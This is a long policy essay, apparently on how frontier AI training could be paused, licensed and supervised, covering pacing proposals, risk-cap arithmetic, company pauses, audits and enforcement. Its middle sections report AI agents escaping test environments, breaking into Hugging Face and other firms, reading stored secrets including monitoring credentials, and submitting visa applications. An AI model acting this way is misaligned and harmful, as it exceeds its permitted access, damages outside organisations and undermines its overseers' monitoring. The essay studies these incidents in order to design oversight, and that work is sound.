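A complete ban might eventually give way to a single project. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting their restrictions could be the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI development project. MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would begin with such a project. Member governments would jointly fund and secure the project, share its benefits and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this.

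A smaller version would include only the United States and its allies. Belfield proposes a partnership between governments and companies that would start with a pilot, gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. He estimates that a data centre for the largest training run possible in 2030 would use 5 gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Few companies could afford that alone, so some might welcome a joint project.

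*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges mid-sized economies to work together because the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Unless other developers stopped, their joint project would add another developer to the race.

If only one project could keep training, its developers would have no one to race. Checking everyone else would be simple, since any other large run would be illegal. Safety researchers could keep working with the newest models, but only if the project hired them or gave them access. It would be much harder to check the project itself, because no competitor's results could reveal that its tests were wrong, and its members might be reluctant to stop something they had paid for and hoped to benefit from.

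### The companies already in front

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter claiming that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask for an immediate pause.

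Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September, saying that pacing means giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it. He said it "does not mean halting model training". Under his plan, each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to start voluntarily because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

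Letting only the existing leaders keep training would preserve the most safety research, as they have the newest models and many of the people who study them. Inspectors would also have only a few companies to visit. But it would protect those companies' lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that the leaders would write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

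Amodei believes a leading company can move others towards safer practices. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it also makes them race faster, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the leader's standards are too low.

Companies that agree among themselves to pause may also be breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of this problem and argues that policymakers could give such cooperation clearer legal protection. Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government support.

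### Anyone who meets a standard

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities and would have to publish their research.

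A single country could adopt a version of this by letting any company that accepts oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips, as Belfield suggests. Newcomers could then enter, and companies would have a reason to invest in safety because it would earn them permission to train. Many laboratories could continue their safety research. The difficulty is that someone has to judge whether each company meets the standard. As with Wheeler's published standards, the number of licensees would also be unlimited.

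### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project has also proposed rules for the United States alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options in August, after about a week's work:

| Option | Example rule | What auditors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing serves outside customers | Whether any training takes place |
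| Minimum shares of computing | 70% serves outside customers and 25% does published safety work | What the company does with its chips |
| Only older models for AI research | A model must have finished training nine months earlier | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | How dangerous the company's work is |

They suggest starting with the simple pause, then choosing either minimum shares or the rule about older models. They think a risk limit would be best if it worked well, but it would take the longest to prepare. They believe the government could impose some form of pacing almost immediately, but concede that some of the rules may need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher found that no existing agency has the power to license AI, which suggests that most of the rules would need one.

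The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all want to try moderate ones.

Under the rule about older models, the public would probably get a model before its developer could use it for AI research, so outsiders would have months to discover its faults. The wait would also delay when a capable but untrustworthy model could sabotage research or influence its successor's training.

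### Dividing up 100,000 chips

Under the minimum shares, a company with 100,000 chips would have to use at least 70,000 to serve outside customers and at least 25,000 for published safety work. That would leave at most 5,000 for making its models more capable.

Auditors would check that the company published the code and results from its experiments on the 25,000 chips, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. They wouldn't have to judge whether each experiment was really about safety. A company that used these chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

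Some of the safety work would still make models more capable. The modelling treats this as equal to another 5% of the company's computing, so the company would in effect have 10,000 chips improving its models, twice what the rule appears to allow.

At the rate assumed earlier, 5,000 H100s could match GPT-4's training run in about three months. The allowance also grows with the number of chips a company has. A company with a million chips would keep 50,000 for improving its models, and either company could raise its allowance by buying more chips.

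The rule would be hardest on a late entrant, because the same shares apply to every company and are easier to meet for those that already have customers. A start-up with 5,000 chips and no customers would have to find outside work for 3,500 of them before it could use 250 to improve its model.

The advantage of fixed shares is that officials would have trouble using them against one company, since every frontier developer has to meet the same percentages. A government could more easily punish a developer through a judgement about risk. Another drawback of fixed shares, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. They would rather save more of it for later, when models are more dangerous and could also help more with safety research.

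### What a 1% monthly cap adds up to

By existential risk, Lifland and colleagues mean the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future or dies out. Under the example cap, each company has to stay below 1% of this risk a month. If one licensee runs at the cap for a year, its accumulated risk is

1 − 0.99^12 = 11%.

Four licensees whose failures are independent accumulate

1 − 0.99^48 = 38%.

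The table shows how the total changes with the number of licences and what cap would keep the total at 11%.

| Licensees | Risk in a year at 1% a month each | Monthly cap for each that keeps the total at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 38% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.1% |

If a licensing body gives every newcomer a fresh 1%, the total allowance rises with each licence, so the body should cap the total and divide it among the licensees. Existing licensees would then have to give up part of their allowance whenever somebody joined, which would give them a strong reason to oppose new licences.

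The length of the pause matters too. Lifland and colleagues work backwards to 1% from a total risk. They suppose that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They also assume three companies, which at 1% a month each would reach 40% in about 17 months. If slower progress stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the cap would have to be nearer 0.6%.

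Lifland and colleagues call their threshold "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure in each hour of flight. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly limit, and the disaster would be far worse.

These sums also depend on assumptions that nobody can check well. Shared errors matter here too, because if all four companies would fail only on the same occasions, their total risk stays at 11%. One licensee is not necessarily safer than four. It may be more careful without competitors, but if it also gets the chips that the other three would have used, it may move faster and have a higher monthly risk.

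The estimate of 1% is even less certain. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% a month, the licensing body would need about 300 months of work without a disaster. Four licensees would together take more than six years to provide that record, and their models would keep changing. If the true risk were 3% a month, a single licensee's risk would reach 31% in a year, not far below the total for four licensees at 1%. Lifland and colleagues cite an outside risk report on several frontier companies as a precedent, but that report gives no numerical risk estimates.

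The assessors would also face pressure from the companies to give low estimates. Lifland and colleagues suggest averaging the assessors' figures, but that would not remove a bias they all shared. The calculation is useful for comparing one licence with four, but a licensing body can't yet use it to establish that a particular company is safe enough to continue.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and each chose its own exemptions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

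OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers presumably kept access to existing models during the pause, since the restart concerned training and internal use.

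Security testing continued during the pause, though it was itself risky. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI could hardly have found the weaknesses they used without letting agents look for them, and it reported finding no easy route that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. But the exempt work repeated the kind of escape that had caused the pause, so a licensing body would have had good reason to require approval before the tests began.

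OpenAI decided to resume training and announced the decision about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

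In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has also said that it expects to slow down or pause temporarily if other frontier developers do so "in a verifiable manner". This position makes sense for a company worried about being overtaken, but if every developer takes it, none will pause first.

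Anthropic has sometimes been the first to pause work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes how it halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning settings for several weeks. On 30 November it announced a longer delay: it had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. No incident had prompted this delay, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

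Anthropic wanted the time for security and for aligning the model, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. The company had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress to start in January.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can help develop future ones. Freedom Bunker reports that safety work is exempt and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's example of nine months is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait. Two weeks is enough for some tests, but probably not for finding faults that show up only after many people have used a model.

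Meanwhile, Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These voluntary pauses show that a company can stop some work for weeks and restart, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stay stopped for a year while its competitors caught up.

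### Late entrants and the end of a pause

A list of exempt developers will go out of date during a long pause, because better algorithms would let companies once too small to matter train the kind of model the pause was meant to stop. The licensing body would have to apply its rules to these companies too, or the pause would restrain only those that were biggest when it began.

The exempt developers would also have an incentive to prolong the pause, because they would gain experience and perhaps better models while their competitors waited. The flu researchers who ended their own moratorium in 2013 had the opposite incentive, because the pause had stopped their experiments. Short exemptions that lapse unless the licensing body renews them would reduce the advantage of an exemption, as would a duty to publish the results of exempt work.

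Companies can plan around a fixed end date, but they can also buy chips and design new models while they wait. If algorithms kept improving at the rate assumed for Tarn, chips that sat idle for two years would become nine times as useful for training as they were at the start. Lifland and colleagues warn that progress could be very fast once a long international pause ended. The AI Futures Project proposes that if the agreement collapses, each side should be able to destroy the chips the other has added since it was made. This would discourage countries from leaving, but a false alarm could be extremely expensive.

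A pause can instead last until certain conditions are met. Scher and colleagues' conditions include several years of success in solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. These conditions are sensible, but people could argue for years about whether developers had met them. IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers a rule that takes effect when automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Developers would then have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work such as serving users and building new applications. Limits on only dangerous activities would probably be easier to maintain than a general ban, because companies could still earn money from their chips.

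Congress may consider some of these ideas in 2027, though Trump could veto a bill. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### Rivals abroad

If American companies stopped and China's did not, the pause could probably last only as long as the American lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at four to eight months but expect catching up to take about a year, because Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on distilling American models. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years.

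A rival could also steal an exempt developer's model, so exempting a badly secured company might help its foreign competitors more than it helps safety research. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead, since companies racing ahead with weak security might lose each new model to China soon after training it. Security should therefore be a condition of any exemption, including one for safety research. The duty to publish is harder to design, because foreign developers can read the results too. That is one reason the domestic proposal requires companies to publish only their safety research, while *AI 2040* would make all AI research public.

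Amodei would pace American AI development and tighten controls on exports of advanced chips to China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The MIRI draft would give the United States and China joint control of the agreement and let each verify the other's compliance independently. Countries outside it would face limits on buying chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other action to disrupt the work. The agreement would require much more intrusive inspection than a domestic pause, because a government can hide chips more easily than a company can.

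An international pause would also make it harder to choose who may continue. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a list of exempt developers that includes only the other's companies. If each insisted on at least one of its own, the agreement would begin with at least two licensees, working for governments that feared each other. The two governments could avoid competing over exemptions by letting nobody train or by creating a joint project, but they would first have to trust each other enough to agree to either.

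## How could licensed developers be supervised and corrected?

A developer that kept training during a pause would have stronger models than anyone else and few competitors to expose its mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all plausible candidates for an exemption from a pause. In 2026, models being tested at each of them broke into other organisations' computers. None of the companies intended this, and two of them learned of it later than a supervisor would want.

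### Break-ins during testing

All three cases happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a company measures how well its model can attack computers.

| Company | When its models broke in | Who discovered it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | 30 July |
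| Meta | Before August | Unclear | Early August |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in ten days after the break-in began, but the warnings had started weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the affected system and the tests restarted. The people leading that response did not understand what the internal team had seen in May.

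The agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI (2026) described the break-in on 21 July but did not mention the warnings from May and June, which it published five weeks later.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into one of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a supervisor cannot rely on victims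 to report break-ins.

The models also behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest of the three carried on, while the newest stopped, although it had already broken into a company by then. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Meta had also been working with Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed both companies' cases to configuration errors. A licensing body that approved only one or two test contractors could spread the same error to every licensee.

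On 25 September, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a new disclosure by OpenAI about events that the Associated Press dated to the summer. According to Stan, the first case before the Super Intelligence Force, in October, concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public within a week of understanding what had happened. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody was reading the records or when those who had seen something odd had not told the people in charge.

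### The recording device

A licensee also has to guard against its own staff. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company worked out that somebody had installed it two days earlier. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

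The engineer is accused of planting it, but he has pleaded not guilty and no court has ruled on the charge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed him and had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors later claimed that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, made over three weeks in September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying Financial Times reporting, adds that one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government. His lawyers replied that prosecutors had shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and described him as a tinkerer who was too curious. If the 160-hour figure is right, OpenAI did not catch the recording within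 two days.

Whoever planted the device got it into a room where executives discussed unpublished research and dealings with governments. A foreign developer could learn a lot from such meetings without stealing any weights. A licensing body would miss this risk if it checked only how well Tarn, the imaginary applicant for a training licence, protected its weights.

### What each kind of supervision can see

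Self-reporting costs little, and the company usually knows more than anyone else about what went wrong, but it can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic published six days after finding its cases, which would meet almost any deadline that ran from discovery, yet the earliest break-ins were about three months old. Such a deadline gives a careless licensee a small advantage, because a developer that never looks for incidents may never have to report any. A licence should also require the developer to search its records at fixed intervals and report the results, even if it finds nothing.

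Periodic audits bring in someone with less reason to overlook a problem. An auditor who reads a sample of records will probably miss a rare event, though. Suppose that an auditor had read *n* of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random. The chance of coming across at least one of the six bad ones is about

1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)^6.

An auditor who read 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of finding any of the incidents, and one who read 10,000 would have a 36% chance. Reaching a 95% chance would require reading about 55,000. At five minutes each, reading all 141,006 would take one person about six years. Anthropic found the incidents in two days, so software must have done most of the sorting. An auditor would need similar software, preferably not the developer's own, because otherwise the auditor and the developer would miss the same things.

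A large training run is easy to detect from records of computing use. Tarn's run would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for about four weeks at the rate assumed earlier, and the owner of the data centre could report that without Tarn's help. The records show much less about what the chips are doing. OpenAI's agents used a great deal of computing to get out of their test environment, but a difficult test also uses a great deal. Agents that can obtain administrator access, as OpenAI's did, might also be able to alter records kept on the same systems, so the licensee should send a copy of each record elsewhere as soon as it is made.

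Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access to a developer's models and records, could have asked in May why agents were exchanging messages and in June why the test was still running. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September as part of Amodei's plan, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Their access to information will matter more than their presence at the company. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the sighting in May and the alert in June. OpenAI disclosed both itself, but outsiders had only its word for how staff had handled them. Anthropic was arranging a wider review in July, with METR reading every transcript and sampling the models.

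An evaluator who has spent a year in the same office may also become reluctant to embarrass people who are now friends. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but more people would then know several companies' secrets. The licensing body could choose and pay the evaluators, and give them the right to report to it without asking the developer first. The voluntary commitments leave these terms to the companies.

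Whistleblowers can reveal what no record contains, such as a manager telling staff not to write something down. They are also the least dependable source, because people who notice a problem may say nothing, as Ivins's colleagues did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars retaliation against employees who assess the gravest risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

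Security measures can make whistleblowing harder. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the arrest at OpenAI, researchers argued that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would reduce the number of people who could leak a secret, but also the number who would know about a hidden accident. A licensee that restricts its staff's access should therefore give embedded evaluators more access.

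### What is binding now

The White House accord of 29 September asks each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

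At a meeting on 3 December the signatories accepted dates for parts of this, which CNA (2026) listed:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. Under the accord, auditors check whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. There is also no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a good result at one company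 may mean something different at another.

The accord is not legally enforceable. The Force is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, but Stan reported that its first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. In August Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) had called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. States have been quicker to use the powers they have. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and others asked it to preserve documents.

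California's Act is binding and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The summer's break-ins injured nobody, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, which Tarn would earn in 26 minutes if its revenue were $20 billion a year.

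Two further California bills concern certifiers and auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers would seek certification voluntarily. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. In Friedman's terms, SB 813 would create certification for models and AB 1405 something close to registration for auditors, but neither would require a licence to train a model.

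The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the company.

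| Measure | Binding? | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Only if the company itself decided to stop |
| Embedded-evaluator commitments | No | No, though an evaluator could raise the alarm |
| California's transparency Act | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not expressly, but it could keep the finished model out of Europe |

Losing the European market would make many training runs less profitable, but it would matter less to a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research, which is the use that worries people most during a pause.

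### What a fine costs

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company the percentage applies, and

0.03 × 365 = 10.95,

so the worst possible fine costs about eleven days' revenue. Tarn would pay $600 million.

That fine would hurt, but Tarn might earn more by breaking the rules. Suppose Tarn skips a required test and releases its model six weeks early. If the model raises Tarn's revenue by 26% over those 42 days, the gain equals the maximum fine. If the chance of being caught and fined is only one in four, Tarn gains on average once the model adds more than about 6.5% to its revenue over the same period. This estimate leaves out Tarn's costs and the damage to its reputation, but it also assumes that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine.

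Raising the percentage would help, and so would taking away the advantage by making a developer that released a model six weeks early withdraw it for at least six weeks. Fines are better suited to late paperwork and missing records, where the company gains little by breaking the rule.

### From a warning to revocation

A licensing body needs penalties that it is willing to use for small failures as well as large ones. The American pathogen programme moves from a 30-day correction through a corrective plan to suspension and revocation, and the same steps could work for Tarn:

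| Step | What might lead to it | What Tarn has to do | How Tarn gets out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | It reports a minor failure late | Explain the failure and fix it within 30 days | An evaluator confirms the repair |
| Corrective plan | Staff overlook several alerts | Meet dated targets for training, monitoring and staffing | It meets the last target |
| Partial suspension | A model reaches an outside system | Stop that kind of test or training | Outsiders try to defeat the new controls and fail |
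| Full suspension | It hides an incident, or thieves could take the weights | Stop all training and internal use of new models | It submits a new safety case |
| Revocation | It hides incidents repeatedly | Give up its training chips and its newest weights | It applies again from the beginning |

The licensing body should be able to skip enforcement steps when the danger is immediate. It should publish the steps in advance so that developers know roughly what will happen if they report an accident. As with laboratory accidents, developers have to face worse consequences for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

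OpenAI's incidents over the summer suggest how this might have worked. OpenAI would have had to report the sighting in late May, and might have received a warning. The alert on 27 June, a second sign of the same problem, would have suspended the tests two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. This assumes that staff recognised the signs, and in June they didn't. An automatic rule would be safer. For example, any unexplained internet connection could stop a test until someone outside the team approved restarting it. Such a rule would sometimes stop harmless tests, but that seems acceptable when the model being tested may be able to attack real companies.

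Whether a suspension ends should depend on evidence that someone other than the developer has checked. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself when to end its pauses.

If the licensing body revokes Tarn's licence, it has to decide what to do with the finished model. Tarn could delete the weights, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy. The licensing body could instead move the weights to a secure facility run by another licensee or by the government, which would at least keep the model available for study and for customers. Both options work better if the licence has required Tarn to keep a register of copies from the start.

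### A licensee nobody can do without

All of this assumes that the licensing body can punish Tarn without doing too much harm. But suppose hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on Tarn's models, and only Tarn's newest model can find certain flaws in their software. Suspending Tarn might then do more immediate harm than its offence did. Both Tarn's managers and the officials threatening them would know this.

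Something similar has happened in accounting. In 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice after it destroyed documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. That same year prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, but only four large firms were left, which made KPMG much harder to put out of business. The prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution, though KPMG still had to pay a heavy penalty of $456 million and accept an outside monitor.

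The most promising answer for AI is to separate training from service. A suspension could stop Tarn from training new models while customers kept the ones they had. That protects hospitals and banks but still penalises Tarn, because its competitors keep improving. This does not work if the model already in use is dangerous. The licensing body could then limit the model to essential users, much as Lutnick did in June when he restored Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Drawing up such a list takes time, so the body should prepare one in advance.

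Another method comes from banking. Large American banks must write plans, known as living wills, for how they could be wound up without bringing down the financial system. Tarn's plan could name a company able to host its models, the staff needed to run them, and the customers to serve first. In Britain, a court can put a failing energy supplier under a special administrator, who keeps customers supplied until another company takes over. An administrator could probably keep an existing model running in the same way. Managing a half-finished training run would be much harder, but the administrator wouldn't need to, since the aim would be to stop it.

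The licensing body could also punish individuals rather than the company. If the licence named an executive responsible for containment, as pathogen laboratories name a responsible official, the body could bar that person from the job without interrupting the company's service. That makes the threat believable even when the company is indispensable. A company could abuse this arrangement by appointing someone junior to take the blame, so the named person needs the authority to stop a run.

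Customers can make a supplier less indispensable by keeping a second one ready. Government departments could require this in their contracts and pay for the extra work of testing their systems on both. This wouldn't be possible if a pause left only one developer with the newest models. That developer would be easy to supervise, but revoking its license would be almost impossible. Licensing a second developer would make the threat of revocation believable again, but it would also double the number of developers that could cause a disaster.

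## Who holds the licensing body and its licensees to account?

A licensing body strong enough to shut down a company like Tarn could also misuse that power, or grow too close to Tarn to use it. It might favour the government's friends, hide its own mistakes or help a small group dominate everyone else. If a model it had approved caused a disaster, the licensing body and the developer might each blame the other.

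### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the decisions of its regulator. This can happen without bribery if officials depend on the companies' experts to tell them whether a model is dangerous. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

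For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten thought companies influenced academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Friedman, by contrast, worried that licensing rules would be strict enough to keep newcomers out. A licensing body could make both mistakes at once, with tests that existing companies pass easily and a start-up can't afford to take. The interviews record opinions, so they are better evidence of how companies might influence officials than of how often companies succeed.

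In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Two years later, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission approved construction anyway, and at first withheld the advisers' report.

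Labour unions challenged the permit. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, because the Commission would still have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once the owners had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Fermi 1 got permission to operate, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. A staged licence for AI would have the same weakness, because Tarn would already have paid for the training by the time it asked to use its model.

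In October 1974 Congress passed a law splitting the Commission, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety the following January. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new agency, which had inherited many of the old Commission's staff.

Critics have since accused the nuclear regulator of too much caution, and in 2024 Congress told it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. A regulator with no duty to promote an industry is blamed for accidents but rarely for useful things that nobody built. Groups outside the industry can also capture such a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, which might all want a central regulator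 to hold it back.

It is still worth separating the licensing body from agencies that promote or run what it regulates. The Commerce Department, which Smith suggests as one possible home for an AI licensing body, also promotes American business, and GAO found a similar conflict of interest where pathogen regulators owned laboratories. A separate body would need enough money to hire its own experts and a rule against officials moving straight to a company they had licensed. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for people outside it, which would give officials other sources of advice.

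### Political favour and punishment

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. He had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager included this in the charges against him. The FBI bugged his conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it heard, while the lawyers could not see some of the case documents. A review board found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by 4 to 1, one day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

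The Commission had a legitimate concern too. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. Most of the commissioners based their decision on his character and associations, not on his views about the hydrogen bomb. Requiring written reasons therefore gives limited protection, because officials with two motives can record only the respectable one.

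Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years when the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision in December 2022 on the ground that the Commission had broken its own rules.

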